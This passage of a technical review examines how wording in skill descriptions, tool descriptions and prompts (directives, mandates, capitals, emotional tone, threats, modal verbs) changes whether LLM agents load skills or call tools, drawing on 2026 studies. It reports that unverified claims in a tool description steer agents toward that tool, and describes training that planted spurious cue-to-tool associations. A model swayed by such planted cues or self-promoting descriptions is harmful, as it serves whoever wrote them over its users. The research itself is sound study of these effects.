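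Some of that may come from Superpowers' tone, but Superpowers also lists common excuses for skipping a skill and rebuts them. The difference between 10 and 5 is also not statistically significant (p is about 0.15, and the turns within a conversation aren't independent). The right target isn't 15 out of 15, because the agent mostly loaded a skill when the kind of work changed, for example from coding to debugging, and had little reason to reload one it was already following. Codeminer42 doesn't explain why the denominator is 15 when its own tables list 17 turns per set-up.

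One of the rules in these skills was to write tests before code. Codeminer42 checked this on four tasks. The agent wrote tests first on all four with Superpowers, on three with the Vercel-style sentence and on one with skills alone. It also did so on all four when the guidelines were in CLAUDE.md and there was no skill to load. A developer can therefore put a short rule that applies to every session in CLAUDE.md, so that following it doesn't depend on the agent loading a skill.

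*Evaluating Skills* (Xu, 2026) describes a similar experience at the company LangChain, where Claude Code never loaded the relevant skill on one task. Prompting it to invoke skills raised the loading rate to only 70%, while explaining in AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md how and when to use them made loading consistent. The second change altered both the instruction's content and its location, so again it is uncertain which caused the improvement.

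### Directive skill descriptions

Directive wording had its clearest advantage in 650 automated trials that varied the skill's description. According to AI Waka's summary in *Why Claude Code Skills Fail to Activate*, Claude Code loaded the skill 77% of the time when the description began "Use when", and adding more trigger keywords made little difference. A description that said "ALWAYS invoke this skill when the user asks about" certain topics, and then banned doing the work directly, raised that to 100%.

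The winning version again added more than forceful wording. The ban rules out the main alternative to loading the skill, and the template ends with "use this skill first", which sets the order. AI Waka claims that neither the "ALWAYS" clause nor the ban works alone, but none of the three descriptions in the summary uses either one without the other.

The accounts also disagree about which trials the 100% figure covers. MCP Directory's *Why Your Claude Skill Won't Activate (2026)* limits it to trials without extra hooks or context, whereas AI Waka applies it to every condition. The reported odds ratio of 20.6 suggests some failures, because a perfect record would ordinarily make the ratio infinite. Neither account reports how often the directive description triggered a skill that the request didn't need, though Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* warns that broad descriptions cause false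 triggers and narrow ones never fire.

### The model, the choice of skills and a planned test

The effect of any wording also depends on the model. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), agents checked blockchain programs for flaws with 83 skills available. With the same harness and skills, GPT-5.5 loaded at least one skill in all 40 audits, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro never loaded any. An instruction to use skills could therefore increase skill use much more in DeepSeek-V4-Pro than in GPT-5.5.

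The number of skills may matter too. Martinelli Benedetti (2026), in *Evidence Over Anecdotes*, describes a test at the software company PagerDuty in which a hook always told the agent to consult the company's standards before doing anything else. The agent loaded the right standards in 45 of 45 trials when a single skill covered them all, and in 42 of 45 when each subject had its own skill. She concludes that the standards should not be split, but a difference of three trials could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

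A larger experiment is planned. Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Roulette*, set out 20,400 trials with four harnesses and two models, and published the design before collecting results. One part compares no instruction with three others:

- "Use skills where relevant."
- "You must use available skills."
- "You must use the <skill-name> skill."

The last two instructions both say "must", so comparing them will test the effect of naming the skill fairly cleanly. The first two differ in force, but the second also drops the condition "where relevant". The set doesn't include a plain "Use the <skill-name> skill". Lee and colleagues will also run each instruction with the relevant skill missing, which should reveal overtriggering.

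The researchers ran ten trials per wording in each combination of task, harness and model, so two loading rates must differ by at least 40 percentage points to count as significant. They calculate that a single comparison would detect a true difference of 25 points only 18% of the time. Pooling all 32 combinations would give 320 trials per wording, enough to detect much smaller effects, but their main analysis tests each combination separately.

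Another part of the plan changes the task only by adding "Collect all the relevant information about this before acting". This is close to Vercel's "explore first" instruction, but it doesn't compare instructions of different forcefulness. It will also measure only whether the agent loads the skill, and Vercel's agent failed after loading it.

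## Whether to call a tool: assertive descriptions, mandates and single verbs

Most of the skill trials combined an emphatic tone with new steps or bans. Faghih and colleagues tested a much smaller change. They offered a model two identical tools, added a sentence to one tool's description, and counted how often the model used each. They found large effects, and their results are the best evidence that assertive wording changes what agents do.

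The queries came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which each query needs one particular function. The researchers duplicated the function and edited one copy's description. They ran 258 queries with the two copies in both orders, which made 516 cases per sentence. A tool's use counted as correct if the model called it with the right arguments and never with wrong ones. The table gives the edited tool's rate first and the original's second.

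| Sentence added to one description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| "This function should be called whenever possible." | 71.5% v 23.6% | 49.8% v 25.4% |
| "This is the most effective function for this purpose." | 79.5% v 18.0% | 58.1% v 18.2% |
| Both statements in one sentence | 78.3% v 10.5% | 66.9% v 8.5% |
| "This function is actively maintained." | 79.7% v 18.6% | 47.7% v 27.1% |

When the edited description included both statements, both models used that tool more than seven times as often as the original. Qwen2.5-7B did so despite a strong preference for whichever tool was listed first. When the two descriptions were identical, it used the first tool correctly in 76.7% of cases and the second in none. If it still never chose the original when that tool was listed second, the original's 8.5% average across both positions means that the model chose it only 17% of the time when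 it was listed first.

### Instructions and claims in the same sentence

With both models, the claim that a tool is "the most effective function" led to more use than the instruction that it "should be called whenever possible". With GPT-4.1, the bland statement that the function is actively maintained also did better than the instruction, with 4.3 times the original's use compared with 3.0 times. The evidence for assertive descriptions is therefore partly evidence that models respond to information about a tool, even when nobody has checked it.

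Stronger praise didn't help either. Two of the sentences ended with the same instruction, but one called the function "highly effective" and the other "suitable for this purpose". The milder sentence had a slightly larger effect on both models. Perhaps "for this purpose" helped by connecting the tool to the user's request.

Faghih and colleagues then tested the best version of each edit on ten models, with 1,316 cases per comparison. These are the averages.

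| Edit to one description | Edited tool | Original tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most effective, and call whenever possible | 81.8% | 7.3% |
| "Actively maintained" | 61.8% | 30.5% |
| "Trusted by OpenAI" | 55.1% | 39.4% |
| Usage example | 53.2% | 31.5% |
| "Trusted by over 100,000 users worldwide" | 51.8% | 43.6% |
| Longer description | 48.1% | 39.0% |
| Professional tone | 46.6% | 44.0% |
| Casual tone | 46.5% | 43.9% |
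| Several edits combined | 56.3% | 18.3% |

Every model chose the tool with the assertive sentence more often than the one without it. The gap was smallest for ToolACE-2-8B, at 65.1% against 18.9%, and largest for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, at 87.2% against 0.0%. Reasoning before acting evidently didn't stop o4-mini from being swayed by an unsupported claim. Rewriting the description in a professional or casual tone made almost no difference, which suggests that the added statements mattered more than the style. Neither tone is forceful, though, so this doesn't show that capitals or "MUST" would fail.

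Combining the edits sometimes made results worse. With Llama-3.1-8B, the edited tool scored 27.4% and the original 3.3%, so the model got at most 31% of cases right. It got at least 85% right with the assertive sentence alone. The long combined description apparently made the model call the tool incorrectly or not at all.

### Why identical tools favour any cue

The test is very sensitive to wording because the two tools did the same thing, so the model lost nothing by choosing either. The assertive sentences changed which tool GPT-4.1 used but did not improve its results. It used at least one of the tools correctly in about 78% to 81% of cases, depending on the sentence, compared with 81% when the descriptions were identical.

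A hypothetical example shows how much a sentence's effect on a tool's share depends on how evenly matched the tools are. If the sentence multiplies the odds of choosing a tool by 7.5, it raises the tool's share from 50% to 88% against an identical rival. If the model prefers the rival by 20 to 1, the same sentence raises the share from 5% to 27%. At 1,000 to 1, the share rises from 0.1% to 0.7%. Real models may not multiply the odds by a constant factor, and a sevenfold effect between identical tools doesn't imply a sevenfold effect between a good tool and a bad one.

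Ties do occur in practice. An agent may have access to two search services, and the company behind one can write "most effective" in its description. Faghih and colleagues therefore suggest giving agents trustworthy records of how tools have performed. But every query in their test needed a tool, so the experiment can show how wording affects which tool an agent calls, but not whether it makes an agent call tools it doesn't need. Another limitation is that all ten models date from 2025 or earlier.

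### From "mandatory" to "do not use any tools"

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (May 2026), Sun, Liu and colleagues built a set of tasks, only some of which need a tool. An easy task might ask for 20 + 20 or the capital of France, while a hard one might ask for a trillion-scale multiplication or the date of an invented treaty. Without tools, the models solved 69.4% of the easy tasks, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones.

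The researchers gave six models from the Qwen3 and Llama families five versions of the system prompt and ran every test three times. Some tasks chained three steps, each needing the result of the one before. The table averages the six models' published results on 450 of these three-step tasks.

| Instruction | Tool calls per task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Tool use is mandatory" | 3.5 | 67.1% |
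| No instruction about when to use tools | 3.0 | 63.7% |
| "Only if necessary" | 2.8 | 63.5% |
| "Expensive, use sparingly" | 1.0 | 66.0% |
| "Do not use any tools" | 0.6 | 51.9% |

With the mandate, every model made 10% to 28% more calls. Most of the gain in average accuracy came from Llama-3.3-70B, which rose from 62.4% to 77.8%, and the smallest Qwen model, which rose from 21.2% to 28.8%. The two largest Qwen models barely changed. Qwen3-4B fell from 82.1% to 76.1% although it made 16% more calls. Sun and colleagues think that Llama-3.3-70B called tools too rarely without the mandate, which is likely why the mandate helped it.

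In another test, the mandate had the opposite effect and reduced tool calls. Qwen3-4B answered general-knowledge questions from six datasets, with a search engine as its tool. It made 1,660 searches in total under the mandate, down from 3,096 with the neutral prompt. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two facts, searches fell from 802 to 367 while accuracy stayed at 26.0%. Under the mandate, the model averaged between 1.0 and 1.5 searches per question. One explanation is that the mandate didn't specify how much to search, so the model took "mandatory" to mean that it had to search at least once, and then stopped.

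These five prompts differ in their instructions as well as in how forcefully they are worded. The word "expensive" also gives the model a reason to call tools less often. The study therefore measures the effect of requiring, discouraging and banning tools. It does not compare calm and forceful wordings of the same instruction.

Sun and colleagues conclude that discouraging tool use cuts calls indiscriminately. Their results on single-step tasks, split by difficulty, mostly support this. "Use sparingly" reduced calls by 0.55 per easy task and 0.35 per hard task, so the models were slightly selective, but accuracy still fell more on hard tasks (11.1 points) than on easy ones (6.3 points). The ban reduced calls by about 0.7 per task at every level of difficulty, and accuracy on hard tasks fell by 41.4 points. "Only if necessary", which gives the right criterion but doesn't help the model apply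 it, had almost no effect.

The averages by difficulty leave out the mandate, although a graph shows its results at each level for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers also emphasise the accuracy lost per saved call, which was bound to be higher on hard tasks because they need the tool. The change in the number of calls at each level is a better indication of the models' judgement.

When told to reason first about whether a tool was needed, the Qwen models avoided some unnecessary calls but also dropped necessary ones. Given the same instruction, the Llama models wrote that they intended to use a tool and then never produced a valid call. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the single-step tasks fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. Spence's YES-or-NO procedure for loading skills had worked well with Claude, so whether this kind of step helps or harms can depend on the model.

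### Calling more often and judging better

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people spot faint signals, separates an agent's readiness to call a tool from its ability to tell when one is needed. Both are calculated from how often the agent calls the tool when a task needs it (the hit rate) and how often it calls the tool when a task doesn't (the false-alarm rate). The numbers below are invented.

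| | Calls when needed | Calls when not needed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 60% | 10% | 1.53 |
| Forceful wording | 90% | 45% | 1.41 |

The theory assumes that each task gives the agent some amount of evidence that it needs a tool. The amount follows a bell curve for tasks that don't need a tool and a second bell curve, further to the right, for tasks that do. The agent calls the tool whenever the evidence passes a threshold. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d prime"), and a larger d′ means better judgement.

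To calculate d′, convert each rate to its position on a standard bell curve, written z, and subtract:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

For plain wording, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.53. For forceful wording, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.45) is −0.13, so d′ is about 1.41. Most of the change is in the threshold, which fell from 1.28 to 0.13 standard deviations above the centre of the "not needed" curve. The agent calls the tool more often but is no better at judging when it is needed. If its judgement had stayed the same, a false-alarm rate of 45% would have come with a hit rate of 92%, slightly better than the 90% it achieved.

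In a real experiment, that small drop in d′ could easily be due to chance. With 100 tasks of each kind per wording, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.3, more than twice the difference itself. The rise in false alarms from 10% to 45% would be unmistakable.

Calling the tool more often can still be the right choice. If 50 tasks out of 100 need the tool, the forceful wording adds 15 useful calls and 17.5 unnecessary ones (the overtriggering that Anthropic warns about). That is worthwhile if missing a useful call is at least 1.2 times as bad as making an unnecessary one. If only 10 tasks in 100 need the tool, the wording adds 3 useful calls and 31.5 unnecessary ones, so it is worthwhile only if a missed call is more than ten times as bad.

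A specific instruction could improve d′ itself by helping the agent recognise which tasks need the tool. "Search when the question concerns events after your training data ends" might raise the hit rate to 90% and leave false alarms at 10%, for a d′ of 2.56, if the agent can tell which questions those are. Sun and colleagues didn't test such a rule. They report total calls instead of the share of tasks with at least one call, so nobody can calculate d′ from their tables.

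### A signal that the agents failed to use

Sun and colleagues also recorded each model's internal activity after it had read a task but before it wrote anything. They trained a simple classifier on 900 tasks to predict from this activity whether the model would fail without a tool. Given one task that the model would fail without a tool and one that it wouldn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Under the assumptions of the invented example, that corresponds to a d′ between about 1.7 and 2.5.

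The researchers then used the classifier to start the model's reply for it. When the classifier predicted that no tool was needed, the reply began "I can solve this directly without using a tool", and otherwise it began by saying that the model needed one. On average this removed 0.48 calls per task and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, a far better tradeoff than with any of the five prompts. A calm sentence worked well because the model got it only on the tasks where it applied. The method wasn't reliable everywhere, though, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy dropped from 79.5% to 69.7%.

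The study's title, which says that agents "already know" when to call tools, slightly overstates the evidence. A classifier can find a pattern that the model doesn't use, and questions with trillion-scale numbers are easy to recognise as hard. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out the possibility that the classifiers rely on such surface signs of difficulty. When they applied the classifiers to the general-knowledge questions without retraining, ranking accuracy fell to between 67% and 80%. The models probably hold useful information about whether they need a tool, but less on ordinary questions than the headline range suggests.

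### One verb

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (October 2026), Gong, Han and colleagues looked for the internal signal that makes a model call a tool, rather than whether a tool was needed. They gave Qwen3-8B coding requests that were identical except for the verb. The model began with the marker that opens a tool call when the verb was "write", and answered in text when it was "discuss".

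The two verbs are equally forceful but ask for different things, and a text answer is a reasonable response to "discuss". Anthropic's guidance similarly distinguishes asking Claude to suggest changes from asking it to change the code. The experiment shows that one word describing the action can determine whether an agent acts, even without emphasis.

Gong and colleagues kept only pairs of requests in which the verb flipped the model's behaviour. The perfect contrast between "write" and "discuss" is therefore a condition for entering the experiment, and it doesn't mean that "write" always triggers a call. They collected 500 such pairs, using five verbs of each kind, and used 300 for the analysis and 200 for testing. They located the decision in four steps:

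1. They ran both versions of a request and saved the model's internal state (a long list of numbers) at each layer of processing.
2. They ran the "discuss" version again, replacing its state at a single point with the state from the "write" version. In the early layers, the replacement worked at the position of the verb. In later layers, it worked at the end of the prompt, where the model chooses its first word. At layer 24, replacing the state at the end of the prompt produced a tool call for every test request.
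3. They subtracted the "discuss" state from the "write" state at that point and averaged the differences over the 300 pairs. The result is a single direction in the model's internal space, which they call the tool-call vector.
4. They added the vector while the model processed "discuss" requests, and subtracted it during "write" requests. Adding it raised the rate of tool calls from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it lowered the rate from 100% to 0%.

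The last step is strong evidence that the direction helps cause the decision. The vector also changed the decision on requests to search the web, query a database and send email, after the researchers adjusted its size for each. A random vector of the same size changed none of those decisions.

The vector had weaker control over tool calls in more realistic conversations. The researchers tested this on customer-service exchanges from τ²-Bench, an agent benchmark, with 16 to 43 tools available and thousands of words of history. Subtracting the vector prevented 36.7% of the calls the model would have made, and adding it produced calls on 70.0% of the turns where the model would have answered in text. Other influences clearly matter once a conversation is under way.

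### What "suppression" means

Gong and colleagues argue that the standing text around the request already creates a strong tendency to call a tool, and that "discuss" suppresses this tendency rather than "write" creating it. They tested this by removing parts of that text and measuring the average probability of a tool call. A neutral request used neither kind of verb. The "format template" is the passage that shows the model how to write a call.

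| Standing text | Neutral request | "Discuss"-type request |
|---|---|---|
| Role, tool description and format template | 85% | 0.4% |
| Role and format template | 95% | 41% |
| Format template only | 100% | 99.5% |
| Role and tool description | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

With only the format template, the model nearly always called a tool, whatever the verb. Adding the tool description made it more responsive to the user's request. Without the template, it almost never called a tool. This is not very surprising, because the study counted calls by one particular marker, and the instruction to use that marker is in the template.

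The researchers also found the suppression inside the model. They broke down the activity in layers 20 to 23 into many small components. Components more active for "discuss"-type verbs contributed about twice as much to the difference between the two kinds of request as those more active for "write"-type verbs, mostly by opposing the tool-call vector. When the researchers switched off the five strongest of these suppressing components, out of about 655,000, the model called the tool on 25.5% of "discuss"-type requests. This is good evidence that those components suppress tool calls, because the wording hadn't changed. Most of the suppression remained, since the model still didn't call the tool on the other requests.

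Suppression is only part of the explanation. When the user's message contained the coding task but no request verb, the model called a tool only 32.3% of the time, so "write" seems to raise the rate, if only by making clear that the user wants the task done.

The same pattern appeared in seven models from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families, and suppression contributed more in all of them. The vector transferred poorly in Granite-3.3-8B, where it changed 43% of decisions on the other types of task. Gong and colleagues measured only whether a call began, not whether it was appropriate or used the right arguments. Adding the vector makes a model call tools whether or not it needs them, as an extremely low threshold would in the signal-detection example.

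Nobody has tested whether "You MUST use the tool" acts through the same vector. An experimenter could run plain and forceful versions of one instruction on tasks that do and don't need the tool, and measure how far each version moves the model's state along that vector. If the forceful wording moved the state equally far on both kinds of task, that would explain why emphasis increases unnecessary calls along with useful ones.

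### How training can tie a cue to a tool

A model's response to a word or label depends on what it learned in training. In September 2026, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*Spurious Tool Use*) deliberately taught an agent a false association through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. The agent had a web search tool and a Python interpreter, and trained on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems.

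The researchers added a cue, such as the label "[REFERENCE]", to every factual question and to none of the maths problems. The cue's wording did not indicate whether the agent needed to search. But "search when the label is present" earned the same reward as "search when the question is factual", so training did not favour the second rule. The table shows how often the trained agent searched on maths problems with the cue and then without it. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, and DeepMath is harder.

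| Cue added to factual questions in training | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Label resembling a web-index entry | 22.6% v 2.7% | 40.1% v 0.9% |
| Instruction to put the answer between answer tags | 23.4% v 1.7% | 9.5% v 0.0% |
| "[REFERENCE]" | 9.5% v 1.8% | 21.3% v 1.2% |

Agents trained without any cue showed differences of less than 2 points, so the training caused the effect. The answer-tag result is the most worrying for ordinary users, because a harmless formatting instruction made the agent search the web during maths problems.

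Cues associated with code had little effect. Yang and colleagues added labels such as "[CODE]" to the maths problems in training, but the agent didn't become much more likely to run Python on factual questions with those labels. They attribute this to differences in how well the agent learned the two tasks. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on maths hardly improved. When using a tool earns an agent no extra reward, the agent has little opportunity to learn to associate a cue with that tool.

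The cue's meaning also mattered, since a label that already suggested looking something up was much easier to tie to the search tool. When the researchers attached the code labels to the factual questions, which the agent did learn, the labels increased searching by at most 3.5 points.

Emphatic words could gain their influence in a similar way. If forceful instructions to use a tool appear in training mainly on tasks where using it is rewarded, a model could learn to call the tool in response to the emphasis, even when the tool doesn't help. Yang and colleagues didn't test emphatic words, and their cues were far more consistent than anything likely to occur by accident. But their results give a plausible reason why writing an instruction in capitals might work on one model and not on another trained differently.

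They also removed the association by changing the reward so that the agent lost half a point for every tool call a second model judged unnecessary. With that penalty, the agent searched on at most 0.3% of the maths problems, whether or not they carried the cue. For the agent trained with answer tags, accuracy on GSM8K problems that carried the cue rose from 81.6% to 91.8%.

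## Capitals, threats and tone that add no information

Yang and colleagues had to train an agent before it would search in response to a meaningless label. Capital letters might affect an agent without such training, because models learn from human writing, where important words are often in capitals.

Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, tested the effect of capitals by changing only letter case. A language model computes its internal representation of each token (a word or part of a word) partly from the tokens before it. Attention weights determine how much it draws on each of those tokens, so a phrase with more weight has more influence on what the model computes next.

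The researchers used 13 models: seven text models that answer directly, two text models that reason first, and four that also read images. They kept every word in place and tried 15 patterns of letter case, most of which gave the correct answer a different case from the rest of the text. They measured attention in the final layer before the model wrote anything.

The table averages the seven direct-answer models' published results on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. The scores fit a sample of about 1,200 questions.

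| Letter case | Attention on the correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.4% | 30.3% |
| Everything in capitals | 2.6% | 29.7% |
| Correct answer in capitals, rest normal | 3.3% | 38.6% |
| Correct answer in aLtErNaTiNg case, rest normal | 3.9% | 25.7% |
| Correct answer in lower case, rest in capitals | 2.6% | 28.6% |

Putting the correct answer in capitals drew attention to it in all seven models and raised their accuracy by 1.8 to 14.8 points. But those capitals were informative, since they appeared only on the right option. The second row is a fairer test of capitals without information, because the whole text is in capitals. There, accuracy changed by between −1.5 and +0.5 points depending on the model, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

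Alternating case drew the most attention on average, but accuracy fell in six of the seven models. Dillitzer and colleagues suggest that the odd spelling makes the words harder for the model to interpret.

The last row is more surprising because accuracy fell slightly in every model, even though a lower-case answer among capitals stands out as clearly as the reverse. The models apparently didn't just pick the odd one out, which supports the researchers' view that models have learned to associate capitals with importance.

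Capitals did little for reading comprehension even when they marked the answer in the passage. No model gained more than two exact answers out of what appear to be 118 questions. Capitals probably help more when the model is choosing from a short list than when it has to find the answer in a text.

Some of the extra attention may also be an artefact of the measurement. The researchers add up the weights on all the tokens in the answer, and unusual capitals can split a word into more tokens. They counter that the effect appears with several tokenisers, but all of those could split capitalised words more finely.

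A separate test avoids that problem. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B 500 ordinary sentences and asked which word had received its "primary focus". It named the word being tested 12.6% of the time in normal text, 92.6% when only that word was in capitals, and 10.8% when the whole sentence was. A model's report about its own focus isn't very reliable, and the question encourages it to name the word that looks different. Still, the result suggests that capitals work by contrast with the surrounding text. If that holds for instruction files, capitalising one rule out of fifty tells the agent something about priorities that capitalising all fifty would not.

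### Whether reasoning cancels the effect

Dillitzer and colleagues report that capitals had almost no effect on the two reasoning models, and conclude that reasoning filters out the typography. The evidence for this is weak, because Qwen3-4B-Thinking got only 3.7% of the MMLU-Pro questions right and gpt-oss-20B got 0.3%, both well below chance. Something must have gone wrong with the test, perhaps because the models ran out of space before answering. Scores this close to zero can't fall much, and they won't rise if the models never give their answers.

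The attention results don't support the conclusion any better, because the researchers measured attention before any reasoning had taken place. The change is also small only in percentage points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, capitals raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's attention to the answer from 0.6% to 0.9%, a larger proportional increase than in most of the other models.

The models that read images showed the opposite pattern. Capitals in an object's description drew all four models' attention away from the picture, and within each family the reasoning model shifted further. It is therefore unclear whether reasoning protects a model from emphasis.

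The study's only coding test is also inconclusive. Qwen2.5-7B solved 11.9% of the problems with normal text and 17.0% with the target words in capitals, which the researchers present as a gain from emphasis. But the model also solved 17.0% when the whole prompt was in lower case. Each gain is about eight problems, so both could easily be noise.

### Emotional wording

Claims that emotional language improves a model's answers go back at least to 2023, when Li and colleagues reported that adding emotional sentences to a prompt, a technique they called EmotionPrompt, improved results across benchmarks. The idea spread as a prompting tip, but tests on later models have found much less improvement.

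In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a short emotional sentence before each question in six benchmarks, covering maths, medicine, reading, common sense, social situations and mixed reasoning. Each sentence expressed happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise, such as "I am absolutely furious about this situation!" The main experiment used Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2.

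Adding emotion to the prompt usually changed accuracy little. The main exception was questions about social situations, where accuracy rose or fell more and no emotion consistently helped. This makes sense, since a model could mistake a sentence about someone's feelings for part of a question about people's feelings.

The published figures for the GSM8K maths problems show how small the effects were. They include a fourth model, GPT-OSS.

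| Model | No emotion | Lowest with an emotional sentence | Highest with an emotional sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.9% | 93.7% | 94.2% |
| GPT-OSS | 94.7% | 92.9% | 94.9% |

GPT-OSS, from the same reasoning family as the gpt-oss-20B in the letter-case study, was the most sensitive of the four models. Angry prompts lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points, which is another reason to doubt that reasoning reliably filters out tone.

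Moving the emotional sentence to the middle or end of the question made little difference. Paraphrasing the question lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 7.8 points, a much larger drop than adding an emotional sentence in front of it caused. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the rewritten questions being less like the models' usual input. A paraphrase can also obscure a detail that the calculation needs.

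The study also tested intensity directly, which few studies do, by putting sentences such as "I am angry", "I am very angry" and "I am extremely angry" before medical exam questions. Stronger wording caused only small further changes, and their direction varied by model and emotion. This is good evidence that more intense emotional wording doesn't improve performance, at least on exam questions.

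Zhao and colleagues still think emotional wording can be used to improve answers. They trained a small program to pick one of the six emotions for each question, and it did better than using the same emotion for every question did on average. But any six variations of a prompt will produce slightly different mistakes, and a program trained on which variation worked could exploit those differences. To show that the emotions matter, they would need to compare it with a program trained to pick among six neutral sentences.

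In a smaller study, *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) report a benefit from positive emotion. They tested GPT-4o mini with 17 emotional prompts written by people and 415 written by the model itself, and rated their intensity from 1 ("that's a bit annoying") to 10 ("THIS IS INFURIATING!!!"). Averaged over all intensities, the relative change in accuracy ranged from −0.1% with anger to +2.2% with encouragement.

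That range is smaller than the study's noise. Accuracy without emotional wording varied from 89% to 93% between comparisons, while the largest gain from an emotional sentence was 2 points. Patel and colleagues ran no significance tests and acknowledge that the small differences may mean nothing.

In their feedback tests, the model reviewed arguments, maths solutions and poems with and without an emotional prompt, and GPT-4o mini judged which review was more positive. With encouraging prompts that GPT-4o mini had written, it chose the emotionally prompted review 61% to 73% of the time, depending on the type of work. With insecure ones, it did so only 22% to 27% of the time. Tone may therefore affect how favourable a review is more than it affects whether an answer is correct, but the pattern was less clear with prompts written by people.

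### Rudeness and threats

Threats gave some of the largest effects. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026) tested seven tones on 570 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an easier relative of MMLU-Pro, running each version ten times. The neutral version had no introduction. One threatening introduction was "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." Unlike the fine in the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, this threat contains no information the model could use. The table shows five of the tones.

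| Tone | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 81.3% | 82.4% | 89.4% | 70.9% |
| Very polite | 81.0% | 80.3% | 90.0% | 72.6% |
| Very rude | 81.2% | 78.0% | 90.0% | 67.0% |
| Threatening | 79.3% | 71.2% | 90.7% | 64.2% |
| Flattering | 80.8% | 78.1% | 89.8% | 60.5% |

The threats lowered accuracy in three of the four models. GPT-5-nano lost 11.1 points, or about 63 of the 570 questions, which is far too many to attribute to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 1.3 points, or about seven questions. That gain is statistically significant, but the test compares repeated runs of the same questions. It is decent evidence that the gain would reappear on those questions, but much weaker evidence that it would appear on others.

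The force of the threats may not have caused the losses. Flattery such as "You are the greatest of inventions" is not forceful, yet it hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's performance even more than threats did. The threats and the flattery were both longer than most of the other introductions and had nothing to do with the question, so they may simply have distracted the models. Putting a calm but equally long and irrelevant passage before the questions would test this.

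Dobariya and Kumar suggest instead that tone switches a model between different ways of reasoning. In their account, threats make Gemini 2.5 Flash think harder and make GPT-5-nano put effort into safety checks. They call this speculative because they couldn't see inside the models, but they did find that Flash Lite's response times varied by as much as 40% between tones. A simpler possible explanation for GPT-5-nano's results is that it sometimes replied to the threat without choosing an option, which would probably have been marked wrong.

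Their results also show that a small test can easily mislead. In 2025 they reported that GPT-4o got 84.8% of 50 questions right with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones. When they repeated this in February 2026, the figures were 82.6% and 82.2%, and the two tones also scored almost the same on the 570 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 8 points higher with very rude prompts than with neutral ones on the 50 questions, but 3.9 points lower on the 570.

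They also cite other studies that disagree. Yin and colleagues (2024) found that rude prompts hurt GPT-3.5 and Llama 2-70B but made little difference to GPT-4. Cai and colleagues (2025) found that neutral or friendly prompts generally did better than very rude ones, though tone had little effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Meincke and colleagues found in the first *Prompting Science* report (2025) that politeness sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. The effect of a threat or an insult is therefore hard to predict and depends on the model, and the potential losses in the 2026 data are much larger than the gains.

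### Why these results say little about obedience

Nearly all these experiments asked a model to answer questions, not to act as an agent, so they give developers limited evidence about how to instruct agents. A model that gets an exam question wrong usually lacks the knowledge or makes a mistake in its reasoning, and emphasis can't fix either problem. But a coding agent that forgets to run `npm test` is able to run it, so emphasis could plausibly help it remember.

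The questions GPT-5-nano answered contained no rules to follow, so its poor scores after threats don't show that threatened agents break more rules.

In these tests, the emotional sentence was next to the question and the model answered immediately. But a rule in AGENTS.md has to influence an agent perhaps an hour later, after it has read dozens of files. A single answer also can't show overtriggering, or whether urgent wording pushes an agent to act without evidence it needs.

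### What "must" adds

Modal verbs such as "must" and "should" can change what a sentence means, even though they look like mild emphasis. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) asked models whether sentences about everyday life were "deontic" (about obligation). They then added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" and asked again.

Adding a modal verb to the everyday sentences raised the share that GPT-4o classified as expressing an obligation from 2% to 98%. For the other models compared, the share rose from at most 4% to between 54% and 96%. People also read more obligation into the sentences with modal verbs, but the effect was smaller. On a scale from 0 to 5, their average rating rose from 1.9 to 3.3, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.1 to 4.9.

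Park and colleagues call this a bias, which is only partly fair. "You must take an umbrella" expresses an obligation in ordinary English, though not a legal one, so a model that classifies it as deontic is arguably correct. The researchers also asked a stricter question, whether the sentence "mandates compliance in all cases". GPT-4o answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without a modal verb. Some other models still answered yes more often when the sentence contained one, and those are clearer cases of bias.

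Which verb a sentence used mattered less than whether it had one. On average, the models classified everyday sentences as deontic 86% of the time with "must", 83% with "ought", 79% with "should" and 64% with "have to". If agents treat instructions in a similar way, changing "should" to "must" will have less effect than turning a description into an instruction. "The project runs its tests before each commit" could be background, whereas "You should run the tests before each commit" is an instruction. Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar difference in the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues.

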